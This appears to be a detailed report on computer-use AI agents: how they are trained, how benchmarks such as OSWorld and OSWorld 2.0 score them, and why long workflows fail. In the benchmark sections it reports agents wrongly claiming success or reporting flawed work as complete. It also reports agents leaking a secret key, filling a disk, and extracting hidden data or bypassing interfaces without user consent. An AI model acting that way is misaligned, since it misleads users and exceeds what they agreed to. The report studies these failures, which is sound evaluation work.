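Tools roughly doubled the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned well but were poor at operating a screen. Agents that could already use the screen gained much less. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of tools, because 72 of the 264 candidate tools came from o3's own code solutions to OSWorld tasks, although reviewers removed those that fitted only one task.

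Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3% and conclude that models use tools too little. But this rate counts only completed tasks, so it cannot exceed the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed 43.3% of the tasks. In about 84% of those, it made the choice about tool use that the reviewers expected, so its low rate mostly reflects the tasks it failed.

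Showing an agent more tools can lower its success rate. The harness normally showed only the tools for the current application. When it showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tool descriptions, the model's success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, another case of extra context doing harm. Combining tools was also difficult. Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 16.7% of the tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, though it completed none of them with the screen alone. Newer models probably choose and combine tools better. There were no tools for the image editor GIMP or the email program Thunderbird because the versions in OSWorld didn't support them.

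### Learning from demonstrations and from trial and error

Developers usually start by training a model to imitate people. The model sees a task and a screenshot and learns to predict the person's next action. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that this works for short tasks but that errors compound in longer ones. A skilled person rarely opens the wrong menu, so demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from that mistake. Once the model makes a mistake, it sees screens unlike those it trained on and becomes more likely to make another.

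The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes a full training process, from further pre-training on tutorials, videos and demonstrations, through fine-tuning on better examples, to reinforcement learning.

ByteDance wanted demonstrations to include the reasoning behind each action. It first had people add explanations to finished recordings, but they could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. It then had them think aloud while working and used software to match their speech to their clicks. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked through unfamiliar ones by trial and error, which gave the model examples of recovering from mistakes.

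In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a newer system from Alibaba, defines each training task by an instruction, a reproducible starting state, and a program that scores the attempt from 0 to 1. For the expense claim, the program could check whether the employer's database contains the right date, amount and receipt. The score doesn't depend on which buttons the agent pressed, so the agent can find a route that no person demonstrated.

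But a single score at the end gives little information about which of a hundred actions were good. Long attempts can also exceed the length of context used in training. Alibaba divides each attempt into shorter pieces and applies the final reward to them, so that actions from every stage contribute to learning. During the last round of training, the average score dipped early to about 0.49, then rose to roughly 0.64. These were training tasks, so the rise doesn't show how well the skill carries over to new software.

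ByteDance also reuses the model's attempts as training data. The best become examples for the next round of fine-tuning, and weaker ones go into the broader pre-training data. UI-TARS-2 completed 47.5% of OSWorld's tasks, a score that leading models have since far surpassed.

### Why training environments are expensive

Each attempt needs its own working computer, isolated from the others. Running eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, with 50 steps per attempt and 10 seconds per step, would take about 11,000 machine-hours. ByteDance used several thousand virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared servers, and had to handle crashes and reclaim machines from stalled sessions.

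Real websites are poorly suited to training agents because they change their layout and block automated visitors, and an agent can't practice buying the same train ticket a thousand times. Developers therefore build copies. According to *WebAnything* (2026), each copy needs its own starting data, a way to reset, and shared state between pages, so that a change saved on one page appears on the others. A copy for the expense task would need a mailbox, a bank page whose charges match the receipts, and a claim form that keeps earlier entries.

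Reliable checks also take a lot of work to write. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the stops, an agent can get credit for a driving route. A check that is too strict may reject a correct answer because of its formatting. *OSWORLD 2.0* used an average of 27 checkpoints per task, had two people complete each task by hand, and ran several agents on it to find loopholes. It also tried using a language model to propose tasks, but the proposals tended to contain unrealistic documents and strings of unrelated operations.

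Later projects automate more of this work. *CUA-Gym* (2026) identifies the supply of checkable tasks as the bottleneck and uses coding agents to build mock web applications and test them in a browser. *VeriCUA* (2026) has a model investigate whether an attempt succeeded and abstain when the recording lacks the necessary evidence. Each investigation takes tens of model and tool calls, about ten times as many as asking a model for a single verdict.

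Mock applications could make practice much cheaper, but their value depends on how well the training transfers. In 2025, Yu Su asked whether models trained this way would work in real environments that differ a lot from the practice ones, as an employer's in-house claim form probably would.

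## Short computer tasks and what the scores mean

Tests of single clicks measure whether an agent can hit a target, but not whether it can finish a task. To test that, developers have mostly used *OSWorld*, a set of short desktop tasks that the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. The best agents completed just over one in ten of the tasks at the time, and now complete more than nine in ten. What the tasks measure therefore matters more than the few points still to be gained.

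### Two-minute tasks with automatic checks

OSWorld has 369 tasks. For each one, the agent gets a written instruction and a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. The agent may have to duplicate two slides or fill the background of an image with green. When it stops, a script checks only the files and settings it left, so an agent that clicks through six menus gets the same credit as one that finds a shortcut. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks a feature, and the agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done. Most testers skip eight tasks that involve Google Drive, which leaves 361.

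In a 2025 review of the test, the research group Epoch AI notes that the median task takes six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 12% take more than 20. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104. In 2024, the people who tried the tasks took a median of about two minutes per task and completed 72.36% of them, while the best model completed 12.24%.

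Skilled office workers would probably beat the human score, which came from college students. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slow attempts came from people learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP as they went. The students also worked on the original tasks, some of which had faults that XLANG later repaired, so today's agents take a slightly different test.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The scores of single models rose as follows:

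| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's first computer-use release | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

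The two launch scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are from *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a paper by Huawei's openJiuwen team. Most of the later scores are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. The score for Opus 4.8 is from Steel.dev, which tracks published scores.

Single models passed the human score in early 2026. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75.0%. Sonnet 4.6 was below the human score in the official run (72.1%) and above it on Wizwand's list (72.5%), so the exact date when models passed it means little. In 2025, Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of that year, which was several months too early.

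Some of the differences in the table come from test conditions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% at launch but at most 31.3% when XLANG reran it in July 2025. Most official scores also come from a single run. H Company's Holo3, one of the few models with two runs, scored 80.4% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba reports 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, but given this variation, that score is no evidence that the model is better than Fable 5.

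### Agent systems with several parts

Systems that add planning, code or repeated attempts to a model have usually scored higher than single models. In mid-2025, CoACT-1 reached 60.8%, compared with 43.9% for Sonnet 4. CoACT-1 assigned each subtask either to an agent that used the screen or to one that wrote scripts. In December 2025, Agent S3 reached 72.6% by using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to make ten attempts at each task, then choosing among the attempts. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent reached 90.2% in July 2026. It can run code, while most single models on the official list work only through the screen.

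In November 2026, Huawei's team raised the record to 93.5% with Claude Opus 5, which scores 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent. The team did not retrain the model. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes changes to the harness at three points:

- Before the first action, the harness records the computer's programs, open windows and files. A read-only pass then checks whether the task is possible.
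- During the task, the harness keeps only the three latest screenshots and repeats the key facts at the end of the context before every call to the model. It counts unsaved edits, and it blocks an action that keeps failing in the same way.
- After each action on the desktop, the harness tells the model whether the action worked. If the model typed or clicked, it also gets a new picture of the window.

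Most of this gives the model information it would otherwise lack or lose, and little of it helps the model find or click a target, so some of what looks like poor computer use is a context problem. The ten-point gain is a generous estimate of the effect of better context, though, because Huawei's agent could also use shell commands, which the 83.4% run could not. The team also wrote most of the harness's working rules in response to failures it had observed, so the rules may suit this test better than other work.

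### Faulty tasks and their repair

By 2025, XLANG had heard from several companies that many of its tasks did not work properly. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Many had little to do with an agent's ability. Some websites had begun to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required. Other tasks rejected correct work. An agent told to double-space two paragraphs, for example, could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. On slow computers, the setup script sometimes pressed keys before the document had loaded, which could also spoil a task.

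The team moved the tests to Amazon's cloud, where 50 computers can run at once, and offered to run other developers' agents itself. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checks and changed instructions only when necessary, so that scores would stay comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions, and that XLANG had changed another 10% since. If the repairs made impossible tasks possible, some of the apparent progress came from changes to the test.

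One Epoch AI researcher inspected every OSWorld task, and a second checked a sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For instance, a few lines of code can fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes installed Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. A higher OSWorld score can therefore reflect better programming.

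In many tasks, the hardest part was working out what the instruction meant. One instruction is to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Only moving the text passes the check, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a careful reader could tell which was meant. An assistant does need to interpret vague requests, but that is a different skill from operating software.

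About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent had to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the check also accepted a zoom level too small to read. In another, it had to find rental cars for certain dates, and the check failed any search that did not set pickup and return to noon, even though noon was not in the instructions. Roughly another 10% of the tasks relied on live web pages and could become harder or impossible when a site changed.

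Huawei's score of 93.5% would be impossible if a tenth of the tasks were still unsolvable. XLANG has presumably repaired some of them since the review, and errors like the one in the zoom check make a task easier. But so few failures remain that many of them may be due to faults in the test.

### More programs and unfamiliar desktops

One response is to make the tasks longer and more varied. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. The tasks use 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and 79 of the tasks run on Linux versions or desktops that OSWorld doesn't include.

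People labeled recordings of agents step by step, producing more than 67,000 labels. NVIDIA's researchers tested AI judges against these labels and chose GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the models. Its verdict on whether an agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Opus 4.8 had the highest score, at 77.7%. Six Anthropic and OpenAI models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, which is too close to rank them with 305 tasks. Their costs varied much more. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.4% at $0.51 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% at $9.56. Opus 5's drop of about eight points from OSWorld is small for tasks with so many dependent parts, but it is only a rough measure of the added difficulty because the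 two tests use different graders.

MiniMax M3, an open model from China, fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9%, and to 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar Linux versions and desktops. It often missed simple targets such as a window's close button. Only 39% of its clicks made progress toward a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. So a model can exceed the human score on OSWorld and still click unreliably elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data rarely covers other desktops because there is little money in getting good at them.

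Checking every subgoal also reveals differences that don't appear in a count of finished tasks. Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, although Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks in full. A partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task an agent gets right, can therefore rank two models differently from binary completion, which counts only tasks with every requirement met. In one recording, Opus 5 completed all its subgoals but took 59 steps in a row that were unrelated to them.

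### Office work seen only as screenshots

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026) addresses two objections to OSWorld. Its agents worked in Microsoft's programs instead of Linux ones, and they couldn't replace clicking with code.

The 52 tasks use Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. An agent receives a short brief and some Office files, then edits and saves them by clicking and typing in a browser. It sees only screenshots, with no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. Reading the page source wouldn't help much either, because Office draws much of its interface as an image. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with a two-hour limit. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

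GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores include partial credit, so 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the files were perfect. Opus lost points only on two tasks that required following a drawn line, and those two tasks accounted for more than 80% of the points each of the other models lost. On the other 50 tasks, all four models scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had made agents fail. It found no fair way to separate the top models on browser use, so it published its findings instead of a benchmark.

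Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis examined seven models closely and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. In the expense claim, an agent with this weakness would put every amount in the right field but might copy €83 from the hotel invoice as €88.

Across all the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An agent that misreads a figure has no reason to doubt it, so these reports aren't necessarily dishonest. But the employee can't tell from the report which claims contain an error, and checking every figure uses up some of the time the agent saved. Trying again is of limited help, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that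 the model got wrong on every attempt.

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks with code tools and no browser. The top models scored two to three points higher and cost much less to run. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while an attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 longer banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents can now reliably edit a file by clicking through a program, but doing so is wasteful when they can open the file directly.

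Using the screen matters most for programs that an agent can't operate any other way, such as the employer's claim form. The study doesn't test any of these. Excel, Word and PowerPoint are among the best-documented programs, so 98% is probably close to the best case for screen work.

### Browsers, phones and other operating systems

Agents also score close to the maximum on short tests on public websites. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites, Steel.dev lists OpenAI's Operator at 87% and several other agents around 90%. gentic.news reports 97.1% for H Company's Surfer 2 in June 2026. These agents didn't all take the same test. Kura's score of 87.0%, for example, excludes 41 tasks that were invalid or had login problems.

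WebArena, which uses copies of websites, has produced lower scores, at least for specialized agents. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) cites 63.4% and 67.6% for one provider's mini and Pro models on a corrected version of the test. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent scored 73.6% on the original version, but its developers had corrected some of the answers and checks themselves, so the results are hard to compare.

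The best evidence on phones comes from *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which covers six platforms under the same rules. It gave agents and people 48 tasks on each platform, plus 12 that combine a computer with a phone. People need about 68 actions and a little over three minutes per task. The agents see only screenshots, and a task counts as completed only if the final state is entirely correct.

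| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

With 48 tasks, each agent's score is uncertain by about three to seven points, so the leads on Android could be due to chance. The gaps on macOS and iOS are far too large to be explained that way. People do about equally well on every platform, but Gemini drops from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. OSWorld runs only on Linux, where agents score highest.

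Some of the failures may come from the harness, which by default gives agents only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. An agent that can't see what it did ten steps ago could easily make such mistakes. Models similarly did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded their reasoning. But the three models beat people on Linux with the same default, so short memory can't fully explain the failures on iOS.

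Training is a more likely cause. Apple's systems require Apple hardware, which makes it harder to run thousands of practice machines, and phones use controls such as picker wheels that desktop programs rarely have. If training is the cause, the gap should shrink once developers build practice environments for these systems, as it did for Linux. It would also mean that agents learn platforms more separately than people do, which would make it less likely that one general skill will work for any program with a screen.

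Near-perfect scores on short tests show that clicking and typing no longer limit the leading models in common office programs or on Linux. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle unfamiliar software. They also can't show whether an agent will stay organized through a long job, because even OS-Omni's tasks take a person about three minutes, while those in OSWorld 2.0 can take hours.

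## Workflows that take people hours

The tasks in OSWorld take people about two minutes each. In June 2026, XLANG Lab, which made OSWorld, released OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than four in five of the short tasks but about one in five of the long ones.

### What the workflows contain

A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the workflows, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. They range from visa forms and purchase orders to video editing and circuit design. More than 40% involve research, education or creative production, so the set isn't a cross-section of office work. Nearly two-thirds of the workflows need at least two programs or websites.

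XLANG Lab built copies of 31 websites for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Because it controls these sites, it can change a task while the agent is working. In 10 of the workflows, messages arrive partway through and change the requirements. In six, something is missing or contradictory and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts that XLANG Lab has given it.

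XLANG Lab scores the agent on the state it leaves behind, using about 27 checkpoints per workflow. Scripts check most of these, and a model judges the rest, which account for about 12% of the total score. Under the binary measure, a workflow counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

The human times are rough. Two annotators each gave a range for every workflow, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints.

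### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

One workflow is a harder version of the expense claim. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be repaid for registration, flights and accommodation. The receipts are in email, the charges are on the bank's site, and the employer has a long policy document and an old-fashioned claims portal. *OSWORLD 2.0* follows one agent through the whole job.

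The agent starts with the policy, and by step 9 it has found the account codes the form requires, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then reads the receipts. It needs the total of $2,353.99 from one Airbnb email, which also lists a nightly rate of $461.50, a subtotal of $1,846.00, a service fee and taxes. At step 139, the agent opens one of the user's earlier claims to find an employee number and cost center that appear nowhere else. At step 249, it filters the bank transactions by travel and matches two flights and two stays to their receipts.

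Next it writes a Python script that assembles three Word attachments from screenshots of the evidence. At step 290 it is filling in the first page of the form, and at step 492 it submits a claim with five expense lines.

The expense claim earned 76% of the available points. The agent got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. A finance department might well send such a claim back, so somebody may still have to finish work that scores 76%.

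None of the individual actions is hard for a current agent, but the agent needs the account codes nearly 300 steps after it reads them at step 9. At 2,000 tokens per step, the figure used earlier for the simpler claim, those steps add up to more than half a million tokens. The workflow also includes a new email that changes the claim and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

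### First results

XLANG Lab tested seven models with a limit of 500 steps. The first three in the table could take several actions per step, and the others took one.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
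| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

Opus 4.8 generated six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed over 50% more workflows. The extra work seems to have helped mainly with the last few requirements of a task.

Each completed workflow cost about $350 with Opus 4.8 and $196 with GPT-5.5, based on dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate. Someone would also have to check which attempts had succeeded, and checking a reimbursement claim properly means going back to the receipts.

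A higher step limit helped some agents much more than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores for GPT-5.5 of 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, scored 20.3%, 39.8% and 49.1% at the same three limits. The step limit constrained Opus 4.7, which ran into step or time limits in about a quarter of its runs. GPT-5.5 did so in only one of 108 runs, and usually stopped on its own, treating the work as finished.

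### Completion by length

XLANG Lab also grouped the results by how long a person would need:

| Human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
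| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these four models completed any of the 17 workflows in the longest group. That sample is small, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 17 about one time in six. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model in the study, so it doesn't show that every agent of the time failed on the longest work.

The first column is more surprising, since even the best of these models failed three-quarters of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. XLANG Lab found that agents averaged a partial score below 0.3 on 44% of workflows under half an hour, and above 0.7 on only 11%. The average covers five models, some of them weak, but a job can still be quick for a person and hard for an agent, especially if it involves watching a video or closing a moving pop-up.

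### How agents fail

In the purchase-order workflow, the requirements change while the agent works. The agent fills in an order form for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. The manager then grants an exception for one camera, and later raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Orders that the agent has already accepted or rejected may now be wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* describes agents treating such messages as background noise.

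Agents also drop requirements in the original instructions, such as a file format or a naming rule, and sometimes lose facts they gathered early on. XLANG Lab attributes this to agents keeping the state of a task only in their reasoning or in a compressed version of it, so a detail can be lost before they need it. A written list of account codes, amounts and open questions would presumably help.

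When information is missing, weaker agents tend to guess or carry on without it. In an application for a student visa document, the bank certificate on file showed $12,000, but the program cost $18,000. Some agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. It still missed full marks because of a fault in the scoring script.

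Some workflows need specialist skill. One is to build a 3D model of a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps, an agent had produced a bracket that looked right but had the wrong cylinder diameter and slots, and it received a partial score of 0.35. Another is to black out every spider in a 19-second video game clip. The agent chose a sensible tool and kept the video's length, but about 8.5 seconds in, it covered the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left.

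The agents could fix many of these errors if they found them before finishing. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's activity, although the completion rates show that there was much to repair. The agents spent about 10% of their activity on verification, but they often checked that an action had gone through, for example that the portal had accepted a claim, without comparing the claim with the policy.

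### Working through code or through the screen

The two strongest model families approached the same workflows differently. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and application interfaces, while Opus 4.7 did about 37% through code and 37% through the screen. Their partial scores were almost identical, at around 49%.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 tended to produce something that resembled the result but was the wrong kind of object. When a user wanted an animated transition in a presentation, it created a series of pictures instead of editable objects. Opus 4.7 used the program more like a person would, but it often kept working without getting closer to an exact result. In the reimbursement workflow, it gathered most of the evidence but got details of the daily allowance and attachments wrong.

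MiniMax M3 switched back and forth between approaches more than the other models and scored zero on 45% of its runs. XLANG Lab suggests that this switching is a cause of failure. It may equally be a result of failure, since a weak model has more failed attempts to switch away from.

Agents also caused side effects that didn't affect the main score. Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for publishing a programming project even though it left a secret access key in the published files. Another agent saw that the computer was nearly out of disk space and filled the rest with audio files. Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 extracted hidden application data in about 14% and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Some of these shortcuts are harmless and a user might welcome them, but the user hadn't agreed to any.

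### Scores since June

The newest binary figures come from Anthropic, which tested three models five times each in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |

These scores aren't comparable with the June results because Anthropic used the tasks that XLANG Lab released in August, along with XLANG Lab's later corrections and further fixes to setup and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic warns against comparing these scores with those on earlier releases. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero whenever their safety filters activated, which probably lowers their scores a little.

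OpenAI reports only partial scores, and it uses a different set of workflows, those that can run without internet access. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on this offline subset in September 2026, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. XLANG Lab itself ran Opus 5, using the official settings.

Fable 5.1 and Astra are probably about level. Yutori lists their scores, 77.9% and 72.6%, in the same column, but they come from different versions of the test. Opus 5 has scores on both versions, which allows a rough comparison. Fable 5.1 beat it by 2.5 points on one version, and Astra beat it by 2.4 points on the other.

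Opus 5's scores on the two versions differ by about five points, as large as many of the gaps between models. Agents have very likely improved since June, but measuring the improvement properly would require running Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 on the August version. The new figures do show that Fable 5.1, with every known fix in place, still left something wrong in well over half of the workflows.

Yutori's list, last updated on September 3, has no entries for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These current models may well score higher, and they may also be cheaper to use on long jobs. Vonk reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) that Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1 and is up to 30% faster.

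### Related tests of long work

AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, which it can reach only through APIs, without a screen. The agent gets one instruction, has to search for the right functions, and makes dozens of calls that depend on one another. It must also obey several layers of company policy and ignore distractions that Zapier has planted. It passes only if every check on the final state succeeds.

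Agents' Last Exam covers professional tasks and lets the agent use whatever suits the job, including the command line, code, the web and the screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks. The scores that OpenAI lists for the two tests are:

| Model | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | Not listed |
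| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 48.7% |

Sol and Astra are only about six points apart on Agents' Last Exam, while Astra's score on AutomationBench is more than double Sol's. An overall score can also hide large differences in difficulty between tasks. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5 passed none of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

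MyPCBench has a narrower focus and tests whether an agent can use the personal information already on someone's computer. Its tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0, with Sonnet 4.6 taking about 46 steps per task compared with 253. An agent could therefore do well on MyPCBench and still lose track of a job that takes hours.

### Memory, the screen or judgment

For the models that XLANG Lab studied, poor judgment about when a job is finished looks like the largest cause of failure. Memory probably comes next, and trouble with the screen third. The best evidence is a set of labels that GPT-5.5 assigned to each run and people then verified. A run can have several labels:

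| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Result plausible but not as specified | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped early or wrongly reported success | 83% | 80% |
| Lost sight of the goal or a constraint | 48% | 54% |
| Misread the screen or couldn't use it reliably | 20% | 46% |
| Possible mismatch with the test or its scoring | 43% | 40% |

The second row is more informative than the first, which describes an outcome more than a cause. It shows that in about four out of five runs, the agent stopped while important work remained or without checking enough.

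Screen trouble was less than half as common in GPT-5.5's runs as in Opus 4.7's, mostly because GPT-5.5 used the screen so little. GPT-5.5 still didn't score well ahead of Opus 4.7, which suggests that the screen isn't the main obstacle. AutomationBench supports the same conclusion, since its tasks require no clicking and even Astra fails more than half of them. The screen matters more in visual work such as the bracket and the spiders, but those jobs would be hard even with perfect control of the mouse, because the agent also has to see precisely.

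The effect of memory is harder to isolate, because when a claim breaks a policy rule, the agent may have lost the rule from its context or had it there and not followed it. *OSWORLD 2.0* argues that agents are weakest when they have to recover information missing from the instructions, keep track of many items or handle changing requirements, and that such tasks score lowest. Its table of raw scores doesn't show this. GPT-5.5's lowest partial score, 37.5%, was on workflows that require following a tutorial, and Opus 4.7's lowest, 36.1%, was on those with a moving screen. Both models completed three of the ten workflows with mid-task messages, which is higher than their overall completion rates. The argument therefore rests on reviewers' judgments about why individual runs failed. The reviewers may be right, since an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its main difficulty, but their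 judgments are weaker evidence than scores.

A direct test would give the same model a better memory and change nothing else. LongHorizon-Harness comes closest, but it also added independent checking, so its gain on these workflows could come from either change.

Legal work provides the strongest sign that thoroughness is a separate problem. In Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, an agent reads a set of case files and writes the document that a partner has requested. It works with files and code rather than a screen, and it can reopen any source it has forgotten. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the graders' criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.1% of tasks. Gaps in legal knowledge explain some of the shortfall. But a typical task has 56 criteria, and a lawyer who receives a draft that fails five of them has to find those failures.

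## How errors add up and how consistency is measured

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it so many chances to make one. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, every step has to be right, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The probability of getting n steps right is then p to the power n. For the 318-step task used earlier to work out costs:

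```
0.99^318  = 0.041
0.999^318 = 0.727
```

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 4% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish about 73%. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single clicks.

The same formula can be used to estimate the success rate per action from the completion rate. Claude Opus 4.7 completed about 13.9% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action per step. If an agent completes that share of jobs that take 318 actions, its implied success rate per action is 0.139^(1/318), or 99.4%, which means one fatal error in about 160 actions. Halving the error rate would raise completion to 37%. To complete 90% of the jobs, the agent could make only one fatal error in about 3,000 actions.

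The 99.4% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it. Some actions are also riskier than others, since choosing the wrong account code can ruin a claim but scrolling down a page hardly can. Opus 4.7 failed mostly by stopping early or missing part of the specification, and these failures are hard to assign to any one action. An agent that always completed 15 of the 108 workflows and never completed the other 93 would also score 13.9%.

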